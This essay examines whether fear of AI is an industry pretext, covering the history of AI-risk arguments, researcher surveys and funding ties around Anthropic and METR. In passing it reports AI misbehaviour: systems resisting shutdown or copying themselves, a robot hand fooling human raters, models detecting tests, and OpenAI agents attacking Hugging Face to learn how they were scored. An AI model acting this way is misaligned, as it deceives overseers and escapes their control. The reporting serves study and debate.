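Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He asked his audience to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would get them out. He didn't think built-in rules would work either, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less useful, and competitors would build the dangerous kind.

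He thought laws would fail for the same reason. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that forbids it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Sacks now makes almost the same objection to Amodei's plan when he says that China will not accept the same limits. The man who made it in 1993 thought the danger was real, and that belief probably helped sell his novels.

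In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and compared this to countries giving up biological weapons. Sun had no evident way to profit if scientists did so.

Philosophers took up the subject soon afterwards. In a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks", Nick Bostrom, then at Yale, listed ways humanity might end. One was a superintelligence whose makers had mistakenly given it the wrong goal. In his example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom wanted societies to slow down dangerous technologies in general and speed up protective ones, but he proposed no law about AI.

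Two papers from 2008 supplied much of the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. One of them, "The Basic AI Drives" by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argued that almost any advanced system will pursue the same intermediate goals, including keeping its final goal unchanged, unless its designers take care to prevent this. Omohundro thought even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off and try to copy itself onto other machines. He ran a small company, Self-Aware Systems, that worked on self-improving software, so he had a commercial reason to make such software sound powerful. But the claim that it was dangerous by default would not have appealed to buyers.

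Yudkowsky's paper of that year appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic book that Bostrom co-edited. In the paper, he warned readers not to imagine an AI with human motives. He argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might want their atoms for something else. He had little faith in plans that required everyone in the world to cooperate, and put more hope in a small, well-funded group that would make AI safe. He had founded such a group in 2000, and it relied on donations. He therefore had a financial interest in being believed, but that interest didn't depend on a new law.

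### A sceptical profession

Most AI researchers took little notice of these arguments. In 2008 the president of their main American association, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel to consider whether people might lose control of AI. The panel concluded the following year that the experts were "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" (quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy 2021). The experts doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen, but they recommended more research on checking how complex systems behave.

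Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks self-interest explains some of this doubt. AI researchers and companies depend on being free to develop AI, he argues, so they have reason to deny that it is dangerous, as tobacco companies denied that cigarettes cause cancer. He expected them to fear regulation, safety costs and bans. He also mentions a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malicious AI. Some senior researchers worried that the paper would hurt funding for the field and contacted its authors.

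Yampolskiy is a safety researcher and calls the firmest sceptics "deniers", so he is not neutral. Self-interest doesn't make the sceptics wrong, just as Amodei's shares don't make his warnings false. But the complaint about funding is useful evidence that people in the field at the time expected fear of AI to cost them money.

### Russell, Bostrom and Puerto Rico

The concern became more respectable in 2014. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was already one of the best-known people in the field. Since its first edition in 1995, the book had included the question of what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. In a 2014 *Huffington Post* piece quoted in Proudfoot's article, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that "it might also be the last". Russell's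 observation that a program may push anything its score doesn't measure to extremes also dates from that year. He benefited in 2016, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start his research centre at Berkeley.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. It was longer and more careful than most earlier work, but *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, summarised its conclusion as a call to be very careful about what kind of intelligent machines people build. The book became a bestseller, and Bostrom also gained from that. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, and $1.5 million of it went towards a centre under Bostrom.

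Musk's gift followed a meeting in Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute brought safety researchers together with people who built AI. The signers of the resulting open letter included Hassabis, Musk, Russell, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The letter was mild and did not mention extinction, so LeCun could sign it and still dismiss that fear. It called for research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, and an attached list of topics ranged from driverless cars and unemployment to keeping control of very capable machines. It did not call for government restrictions on AI. By the summer, 37 research teams had won grants totaling about $7 million.

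Many people remained unconvinced. *The Ethics of the Singularity*, which the Boston broadcaster GBH published two weeks after the letter, called the idea science fiction. It said that nobody had yet made a system that was "even a little bit intelligent", and that a program like Apple's voice assistant Siri only displayed the intelligence of the people who designed it.

### From arguments to experiments

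Michael Littman, an American computer scientist, objected in 2015 that serious work on the safety of human-level AI was futile while nobody understood how to build it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites an interview in which he compared such work to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". The objection was reasonable for most of what people had written until then. Researchers could answer it only by finding versions of the problem in systems that already existed.

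"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did this in June 2016. Its lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, worked at Google, and their four co-authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They used a cleaning robot to explain five problems that a researcher could study in the laboratory:

- The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- If it earns points for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes.
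- Its owner can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- It shouldn't try out a wet mop on an electrical socket to see what happens.
- It might learn to clean an office and then use methods that are dangerous on a factory floor.

The paper dealt with accidents, and its authors said that readers needn't believe in extreme scenarios to find the problems worth solving.

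Experiments followed quickly. In 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip without writing a rule for scoring backflips. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the better one. A second program learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the score. About 900 choices were enough. In another task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to the person to have grasped the object. This failure, which a sceptic could watch on video, is an example of the problem of work that only looks right.

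Later that year DeepMind released a set of simple grid-shaped worlds to test for several such failures, including interference with an off switch. Neither of the two standard learning programs its researchers tried solved them satisfactorily. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still jumped over obstacles well but often pursued the wrong goal, running past the coin to the right-hand end.

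All these systems were weak, and none of the experiments shows that a much stronger one would try to take control. They do show that machines can fail in the ways Wiener and Omohundro described, which was an open question when they wrote. The backflip method later helped turn language models into usable chatbots, including ChatGPT. A critic can fairly say that safety research made its sponsors a great deal of money, although they didn't need a law to make it.

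### How small the field stayed

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period, but the articles made up only about 2% of AI research. The count used a broad definition that included work on the reliability and fairness of ordinary systems, so the share that dealt with severe harm from advanced AI was smaller.

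Counts of people give a similar picture. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people in the world worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. Stephen McAleese published a count of about 1,100 in 2025, including about 600 who did technical research. Both figures are rough because they depend on a judgment about whose work qualifies.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that AI safety can't be a significant scheme to collect money, since so few people work on it. This doesn't fully rule out a financial motive, because a few hundred people can still want to keep their jobs. The small number of workers is stronger evidence against an industry campaign, since companies promoting the fear before 2022 would probably have paid more people to work on it.

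### The founders before they had products

Shane Legg raised the danger in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, if anything ever did. In a 2011 interview, when DeepMind had no product, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance of a terrible outcome at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

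Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI was founded that December and began selling access to a language model only in 2020. Amodei and Olah wrote about AI accidents in 2016, five years before they helped found Anthropic and seven before it released its chatbot Claude. Amodei and another future co-founder, Jack Clark, also helped write a 2018 report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. However, Amodei was already working in the industry when he wrote both, first at Google and then at OpenAI.

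The concern also helped the companies get started. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first big investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. OpenAI presented itself as a safer developer of AI than a company that had to make a profit. Without the warnings, some of these companies might not exist. That history is unusual for a pretext, but it does mean that being worried about AI helped some people raise money and recruit staff well before 2023.

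### The first calls for regulation

Musk seems to have been the first leading figure in the industry to ask for regulation. At MIT in October 2014 he compared building AI to "summoning the demon" and said he increasingly thought there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He had invested in DeepMind, and later said he did so to keep an eye on it.

Altman went into more detail in a second blog post in March 2015. He thought governments should watch for signs that someone was training a superhuman machine, and that companies should periodically show regulators what their systems could do. He would have required a person to approve each round of improvement in self-improving software. He also wanted outside experts to review parts of the code and governments to fund groups that followed the rules. Altman thanked Amodei for commenting on a draft. The law that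 Amodei proposed in November 2026 includes several of these ideas, among them human control over each step of self-improvement.

At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, which invested in hundreds of start-ups, the kind of companies that critics say regulation would shut out. This makes it less likely that he wanted to protect a large company, and he didn't have one. But he was close to starting an AI laboratory, which he proposed to Musk that May in an email later disclosed in court. A critic could therefore say that he expected to lead one of the groups that would qualify for public money. The post fits both that reading and the simpler one that he was worried, wanted rules and then decided to build AI himself.

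In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a "fundamental risk" to civilization and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. He co-chaired OpenAI, which had no products to sell yet, and ran Tesla, which was selling cars with driver-assistance software. Later that month Mark Zuckerberg called people who talked up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Zuckerberg's company had invested much more in AI than OpenAI had, and he argued against the alarm, as Samuel had in 1960. Musk's appeal did not lead to a national law on frontier models.

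### Sixty years without an explosion

Sceptics see very little evidence in the same history. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint dated 30 November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis writes that nobody has observed the self-sustaining improvement Good predicted in his paper sixty years ago. He says that experiments meant to produce it gave modest gains for a round or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers thought of every major new design between 2023 and 2025. Models improved smoothly as companies used more computing power, and his graph shows no point at which they began to improve themselves.

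He also argues that progress is getting more expensive. By his figures, yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on a widely used test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The spending figures are relevant, but the test scores are poor evidence. The best models were already scoring close to 90%, so they could not have gained another 16 points however fast they were improving.

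El Louadi is right that some of the predictions failed. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. Vinge's range doesn't end for another four years. But another forecast from the same period was right. Friends of Wiener expected a computer to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and one earned the rank of master in 1983.

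Sixty years without an intelligence explosion count against the theory only to the extent that it predicted one in that time. If it gave a 1% chance of an explosion in each year after 1965, the chance of sixty years without one would be about 55%, so a reader should cut the odds that the theory is true by nearly half. But Good's argument is about what happens once a machine is better than people at designing machines. Nobody had such a machine in those sixty years, so that claim hasn't been tested. The sixty years should make readers doubt Good's dates much more than his mechanism. They also give readers no reason to believe the mechanism, which is El Louadi's better point.

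El Louadi concedes that his data don't rule out a later acceleration. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This weakens his claim that people do all the important work. But the figures rely on ratings made by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

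A more independent test supports El Louadi. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they don't amount to the sustained improvement without human help that Good described.

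The claim that progress shows no break has also become harder to defend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. El Louadi's graph shows how well models predict text as computing power grows, and that curve can stay smooth while the number of tasks the models can do grows quickly. The faster rise in Epoch's index could come from heavier investment, so it doesn't prove that AI is improving itself.

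El Louadi also lists harm from a misaligned superintelligence as a danger that nobody has observed. That remains literally true, because nobody has built a superintelligence. But he also said that current models had none of the properties that would make such scenarios plausible. That claim is hard to reconcile with what happened eight months later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was being scored.

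### An old fear with new backers

The dates rule out the simplest form of the pretext claim, that AI companies invented the fear to win regulation. Wiener raised the concern decades before Anthropic existed, Vinge thought laws were useless, and Good wanted the machine built. The history also makes it harder to claim that Legg, Altman and Amodei were insincere, since they voiced the concern before they had products for a law to protect. It doesn't rule out a later change of heart, because a person may keep repeating something he no longer believes once it has become useful.

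The concern's age doesn't refute the promotion claim, which is about why an old idea suddenly reached presidents and parliaments in 2023. Models had improved greatly just before then. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so people who had ignored the warnings could now talk to a model themselves. That would explain the new attention even if nobody had promoted the idea. But the companies' commercial interests grew at the same time and for the same reason, so we can't distinguish the two explanations by timing alone.

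Some of the concern's backers later invested in an AI company. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose money supports Open Philanthropy, invested in the same round. Both men had been giving money to AI safety for years before Anthropic existed, so the investment doesn't explain why they were worried. But when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, two of the largest donors to AI safety research owned part of a company that such an agency would regulate.

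## Whether people without a stake share the concern

About half of the AI researchers who answered the latest large survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something as bad. Most of them probably don't work for a frontier developer. Organizations that specialize in AI safety are harder to treat as independent, because many have the same few donors, some of whom own part of Anthropic.

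### How much a warning should count

A disinterested expert's warning is stronger evidence than a company's, and a warning that goes against the speaker's own interests is stronger still. Bayes' rule quantifies the difference by multiplying the reader's odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in each row below. The numbers are invented for illustration and assume the reader starts with a 10% belief, or odds of 1 to 9.

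| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| A disinterested researcher | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| Someone who pays a price to warn | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |

Someone who has to give up a job and shares to speak out will often stay silent even if the danger is real. But they would very rarely make that sacrifice if there were no danger, so their warning is much stronger evidence than the company's.

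A researcher's silence is also evidence. The researcher in the table stays silent 40% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it isn't, so her silence should lower the reader's belief in the danger from 10% to about 5%. Newspapers report warnings much more often than silence, which is a good reason to look at surveys that ask everyone.

A second researcher's warning adds as much evidence as the first only if she reached her view independently. Two disinterested researchers who reached their views separately would raise the reader's belief that the danger is real to 50%. But suppose the second studied under the first, and would repeat his warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Together they would raise that belief only to about 27%. People who share a teacher, an employer or a donor can all be honest and still provide little more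 evidence than one of them would alone.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a survey question about extinction. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models were probably trained on published expert polls, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond those polls.

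### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known surveys since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have stayed nearly identical, so readers can compare the answers over time. For the 2023 survey, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Grace and her colleagues reported the answers of the 2,778 who responded, a 15% response rate, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

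Each respondent got one of three versions of the question about extinction at random. The general version asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question also covers outcomes in which humans survive but are disempowered, so the answers aren't estimates of extinction alone.

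AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. The group kept 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across the three versions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

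The doubling of the median makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose by about two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. The respondents answered 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and 21 months before Amodei called for a slowdown, so neither event can have influenced them.

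The respondents would have been a poor choice for an industry campaign to frighten the public into regulating AI. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information such as deepfakes, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. They also disagreed about policy. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

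AI researchers have a stake too, but as Yampolskiy argued, it mostly gives them reason to play down the danger. Some, though, would gain from the extra safety research that 72% of respondents wanted.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

The most common objection is that worried researchers may be more likely to take part. *Scientific American* headlined its article on the 2023 results *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. An audience at a Harvard event on existential risk shows how much self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median answer to a similar question was in the 40–60% range before the event started.

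In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers the objection that people worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and the group paid people to respond. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. She accepts that AI safety researchers probably responded more often than others, but only about a tenth of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest.

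Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought about that subject only a little or very little, whose median was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have filled in the survey because they feared extinction, so fear alone can't have produced the headline figure. But a researcher who has barely thought about the question is giving a first impression, and expertise in image recognition doesn't make that impression a reliable forecast. Grace says that readers should treat the numbers as rough estimates.

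The response rate in 2024 was low, but even if every nonrespondent thought the danger was zero, about 760 published AI researchers, or roughly 4% of everyone invited, would still have given it at least a 10% chance. So it is false that nobody serious in the field believes in the danger, whatever the nonrespondents think, but the claim that half the field believes in it depends on respondents being fairly typical.

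The wording of the questions also affects the answers. In 2023, one version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. Its median answer was 10%, twice that of the general version. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause such a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause evidently made the danger easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, depending on the question.

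Surveys that don't bring up extinction get a different result. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers with an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts points out that the response rate was just 4%. This is compatible with the 10% figure, since a person may give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show that researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

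A small poll from October 2026 suggests that the worry is now more immediate. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% ruled it out. But 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be off by nine points even if Cybernews had picked people at random. The poll also came three months after the Hugging Face attack.

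### Why experts disagree

In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk. He found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for that concern. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

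People who believe in the danger like this result because it suggests that the sceptics haven't read the arguments. It could also mean that people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. Catholic theologians are more likely than other people to know the word "transubstantiation", but their familiarity with it doesn't show that the doctrine is true.

Another group of outsiders is much less worried. "Superforecasters" are people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events, and few of them have any connection with AI companies. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them and AI specialists how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, against 3% for the specialists. This is the best evidence that disinterested people who think carefully may find the risk small. However, the superforecasters'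 record comes from questions settled within a year or two, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to a question about 2100.

The institute later had sceptics and worried experts debate for about two months, but neither side changed its views much. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the same disagreement through interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break the interviews down into premises, and two people checked a sample. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

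Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Yampolskiy and find that both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do. The two disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. Across the whole debate, Koçak and colleagues find that forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect divide the two sides more than values do. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the study examines the reasons people give in public, which may not be their real ones. Still, these findings are what we would expect if the two sides sincerely disagreed about how machines behave.

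### A panel chosen by governments

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, more than a hundred experts contribute to it, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated people to its advisory panel. The countries have conflicting interests in AI, and most host no frontier developer that a law could protect.

The second edition, published in February 2026, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It says that systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working on their own for long periods. It also says that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested, which makes tests less reliable. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

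The report's position is much milder than Yudkowsky's, and milder than Amodei's in September. It came out five months before the Hugging Face attack. Bengio already held strong views when he became chairman, so a sceptic might discount the report a little. But a chairman who wanted to spread alarm would hardly have written that current systems were incapable of the disaster he feared.

### Who pays for AI safety

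Dustin Moskovitz, his wife, Cari Tuna, and Jaan Tallinn fund a large part of the AI safety work done outside AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose reviewers advise him and a few other donors on which grants to make. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021.

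Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and Tallinn have funded many of the organizations that people cite as outside authorities. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the first donors to Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, and Open Philanthropy had paid to start Russell's research centre. Open Philanthropy has also supported AI Impacts, whose surveys take up the first half of this debate. Grace defends AI Impacts by saying that money for such work has been easy to find, so she has had little reason to please any particular donor.

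AI companies also contribute, though less. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, reports on its *Financial Transparency* page that OpenAI gave it about $120,000 worth of free product use in March 2026.

The personal ties are also close. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. They later married, and she became president of Anthropic, where he now works.

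Christiano's case shows why counting the people who share the concern can mislead. He founded the research centre from which METR, the evaluator, emerged, and was one of the first trustees of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him warning of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". He is an accomplished researcher and may well be right. But given his ties to both organisations, the same warning from Christiano, METR and Anthropic would not amount to three independent opinions.

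### Could the donors be doing it for profit?

Forbes put the Anthropic holding that Moskovitz gave away at up to 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz says that all the shares belong to his foundation and that he gets no personal benefit. The foundation does benefit, because it can give away more if Anthropic does well.

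Townhall claims that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. That figure is doubtful, since much of his AI money pays for technical research. Even if it is right, the foundation's 0.8% stake would gain $1 billion only if the campaign raised Anthropic's value by $125 billion. An investor could surely find an easier way to make money, especially since the campaign might also lead to a ban that would hurt the investment.

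Tallinn's giving fits a profit motive even less well. He signed the call for a pause in 2023, and his fund has recommended grants to Yudkowsky's institute, which wants to outlaw the product that Anthropic hopes to build. If Yudkowsky got the treaty he wants, Tallinn's Anthropic shares would lose most of their value. More likely, both men feared AI, gave money to people who shared the fear, and invested in a company whose founders also shared it.

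This is still a problem for readers who want independent evidence, because the donors can change the debate without buying anyone's opinion. If they pay 500 worried researchers and no unworried ones, the public hears from 500 honest people and might conclude that everyone who studies the subject is worried. The promotion claim is partly right, because money made the warnings more prominent. It is wrong if it means that the donors gave in order to increase Anthropic's profits, since both began giving before the company existed.

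### Building a field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (*First Monday*, 2024) that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and extinction merged into one community. They say four kinds of activity hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might find the subject on a forum, get advice from a charity on how to work on it, win an essay prize and then take a job in a company or a government office. At each stage, the people who judge her work are likely to share her assumptions.

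Most academic fields recruit in a similar way. Cancer researchers, for example, tend to think that cancer matters, but they can point to patients. A field whose central danger has not happened yet relies more on its members' judgment, so it matters more if they all learned that judgment from one another. The article shows how a mistaken belief could survive in such a community, but it doesn't show that this community's belief is mistaken.

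In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system for advanced AI. Critics told *Politico* that such a system could help companies with ties to Open Philanthropy, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Horizon said it did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risk and took no part in the policy debate.

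Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since 1973. *Politico* found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for a group of AI fellows there. A fellow can influence how a senator understands a technical subject, especially in an office where nobody else knows much about it. The reporting established who paid the fellows, but not that any of them changed a bill on a donor's behalf.

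### Who is left

A strict reader might exclude everyone who has taken money from these donors or works for an AI company. That would rule out many of the most vocal people, as well as the 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic whose interviews the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

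Hinton's concern is harder to attribute to self-interest. He left Google at 75, does not run an institute that needs grants, and has an early investment in Cohere that would lose value if governments restricted AI. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

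The dates also make Bengio and Russell look more independent. Bengio began to warn publicly in 2023, two years before LawZero received its first donations, and Russell did so in 2014, two years before the grant for his centre. The money can't have caused opinions they already held, although it may make those opinions harder to give up. The survey respondents also still count as independent, since the great majority of people who publish at the main AI conferences don't work on AI safety.

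### The dispute over METR

Independence matters most for the organizations that examine the companies. One of these is METR, which Amodei named in September and Sacks considers too close to Anthropic. Two days after Amodei's essay, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) went further in a post on X. He claimed that Anthropic's rising share price enriches Moskovitz's foundation, which funds both METR and journalism that spreads fear of AI, and that this fear increases demand for METR's services. He called this a "regulatory capture machine" and wanted Congress to investigate.

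METR says on its website that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". It relies on donations, and says it can't accept any from people who work for frontier developers. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also names pooled funds and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. Companies give it access to their models and what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it use those models without paying. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

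The main accusations hold up unevenly against these and other records:

| Accusation | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has METR on its payroll (Bass) | METR denies taking money from any AI company. Anthropic does give it free use of models. |
| Open Philanthropy part-funds METR (The American Conservative) | METR's list of donors does not include it, but the list is incomplete, and pooled funds can pass on money from many people. |
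| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round (Townhall) | Anthropic's announcement of May 2021 names Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as one of several other investors. |
| Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio (Bass) | Unproven. Protos finds $10.1 billion of assets in its latest tax filing, which does not name Anthropic. |
| Amodei's associates and relatives control the evaluators (Hot Air) | The friendships and his sister's marriage are real. They are not evidence that anyone at Anthropic controls METR. |

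The foundation's filing, which lists $10.1 billion in assets, is older than Bass's $7.7 billion valuation of the shares, so dividing one figure by the other can't test his claim about the portfolio. If the filing counted the shares at $500 million, Bass's figure for early 2025, and nothing else changed, the foundation would now have about $17.3 billion, about 45% of it in Anthropic shares.

METR's own donor list is better evidence of a link to Anthropic's investors than anything about Moskovitz, the donor critics have mostly focused on. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy includes Schmidt Sciences, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Jane Street has invested since. METR doesn't publish how much each donor gave, so outsiders can't tell whether these donors provide 5% of its budget or 50%. A full list with amounts, like the one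 Epoch AI publishes for larger gifts, would do much to settle the argument.

It is also unclear which way these interests would push METR. Donors who fear AI might like reports that models are dangerous, while people who own Anthropic shares would prefer reports that Anthropic's models are safe. A bias toward exaggerating the danger of AI and a bias toward excusing Anthropic would therefore pull METR's reports on Anthropic's models in opposite directions.

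### Access and payment

METR's social ties and its dependence on access are more worrying than its donors. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) notes that Beth Barnes, who runs METR, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that members of her team come from the leading labs, including Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would usually have to withdraw from an audit.

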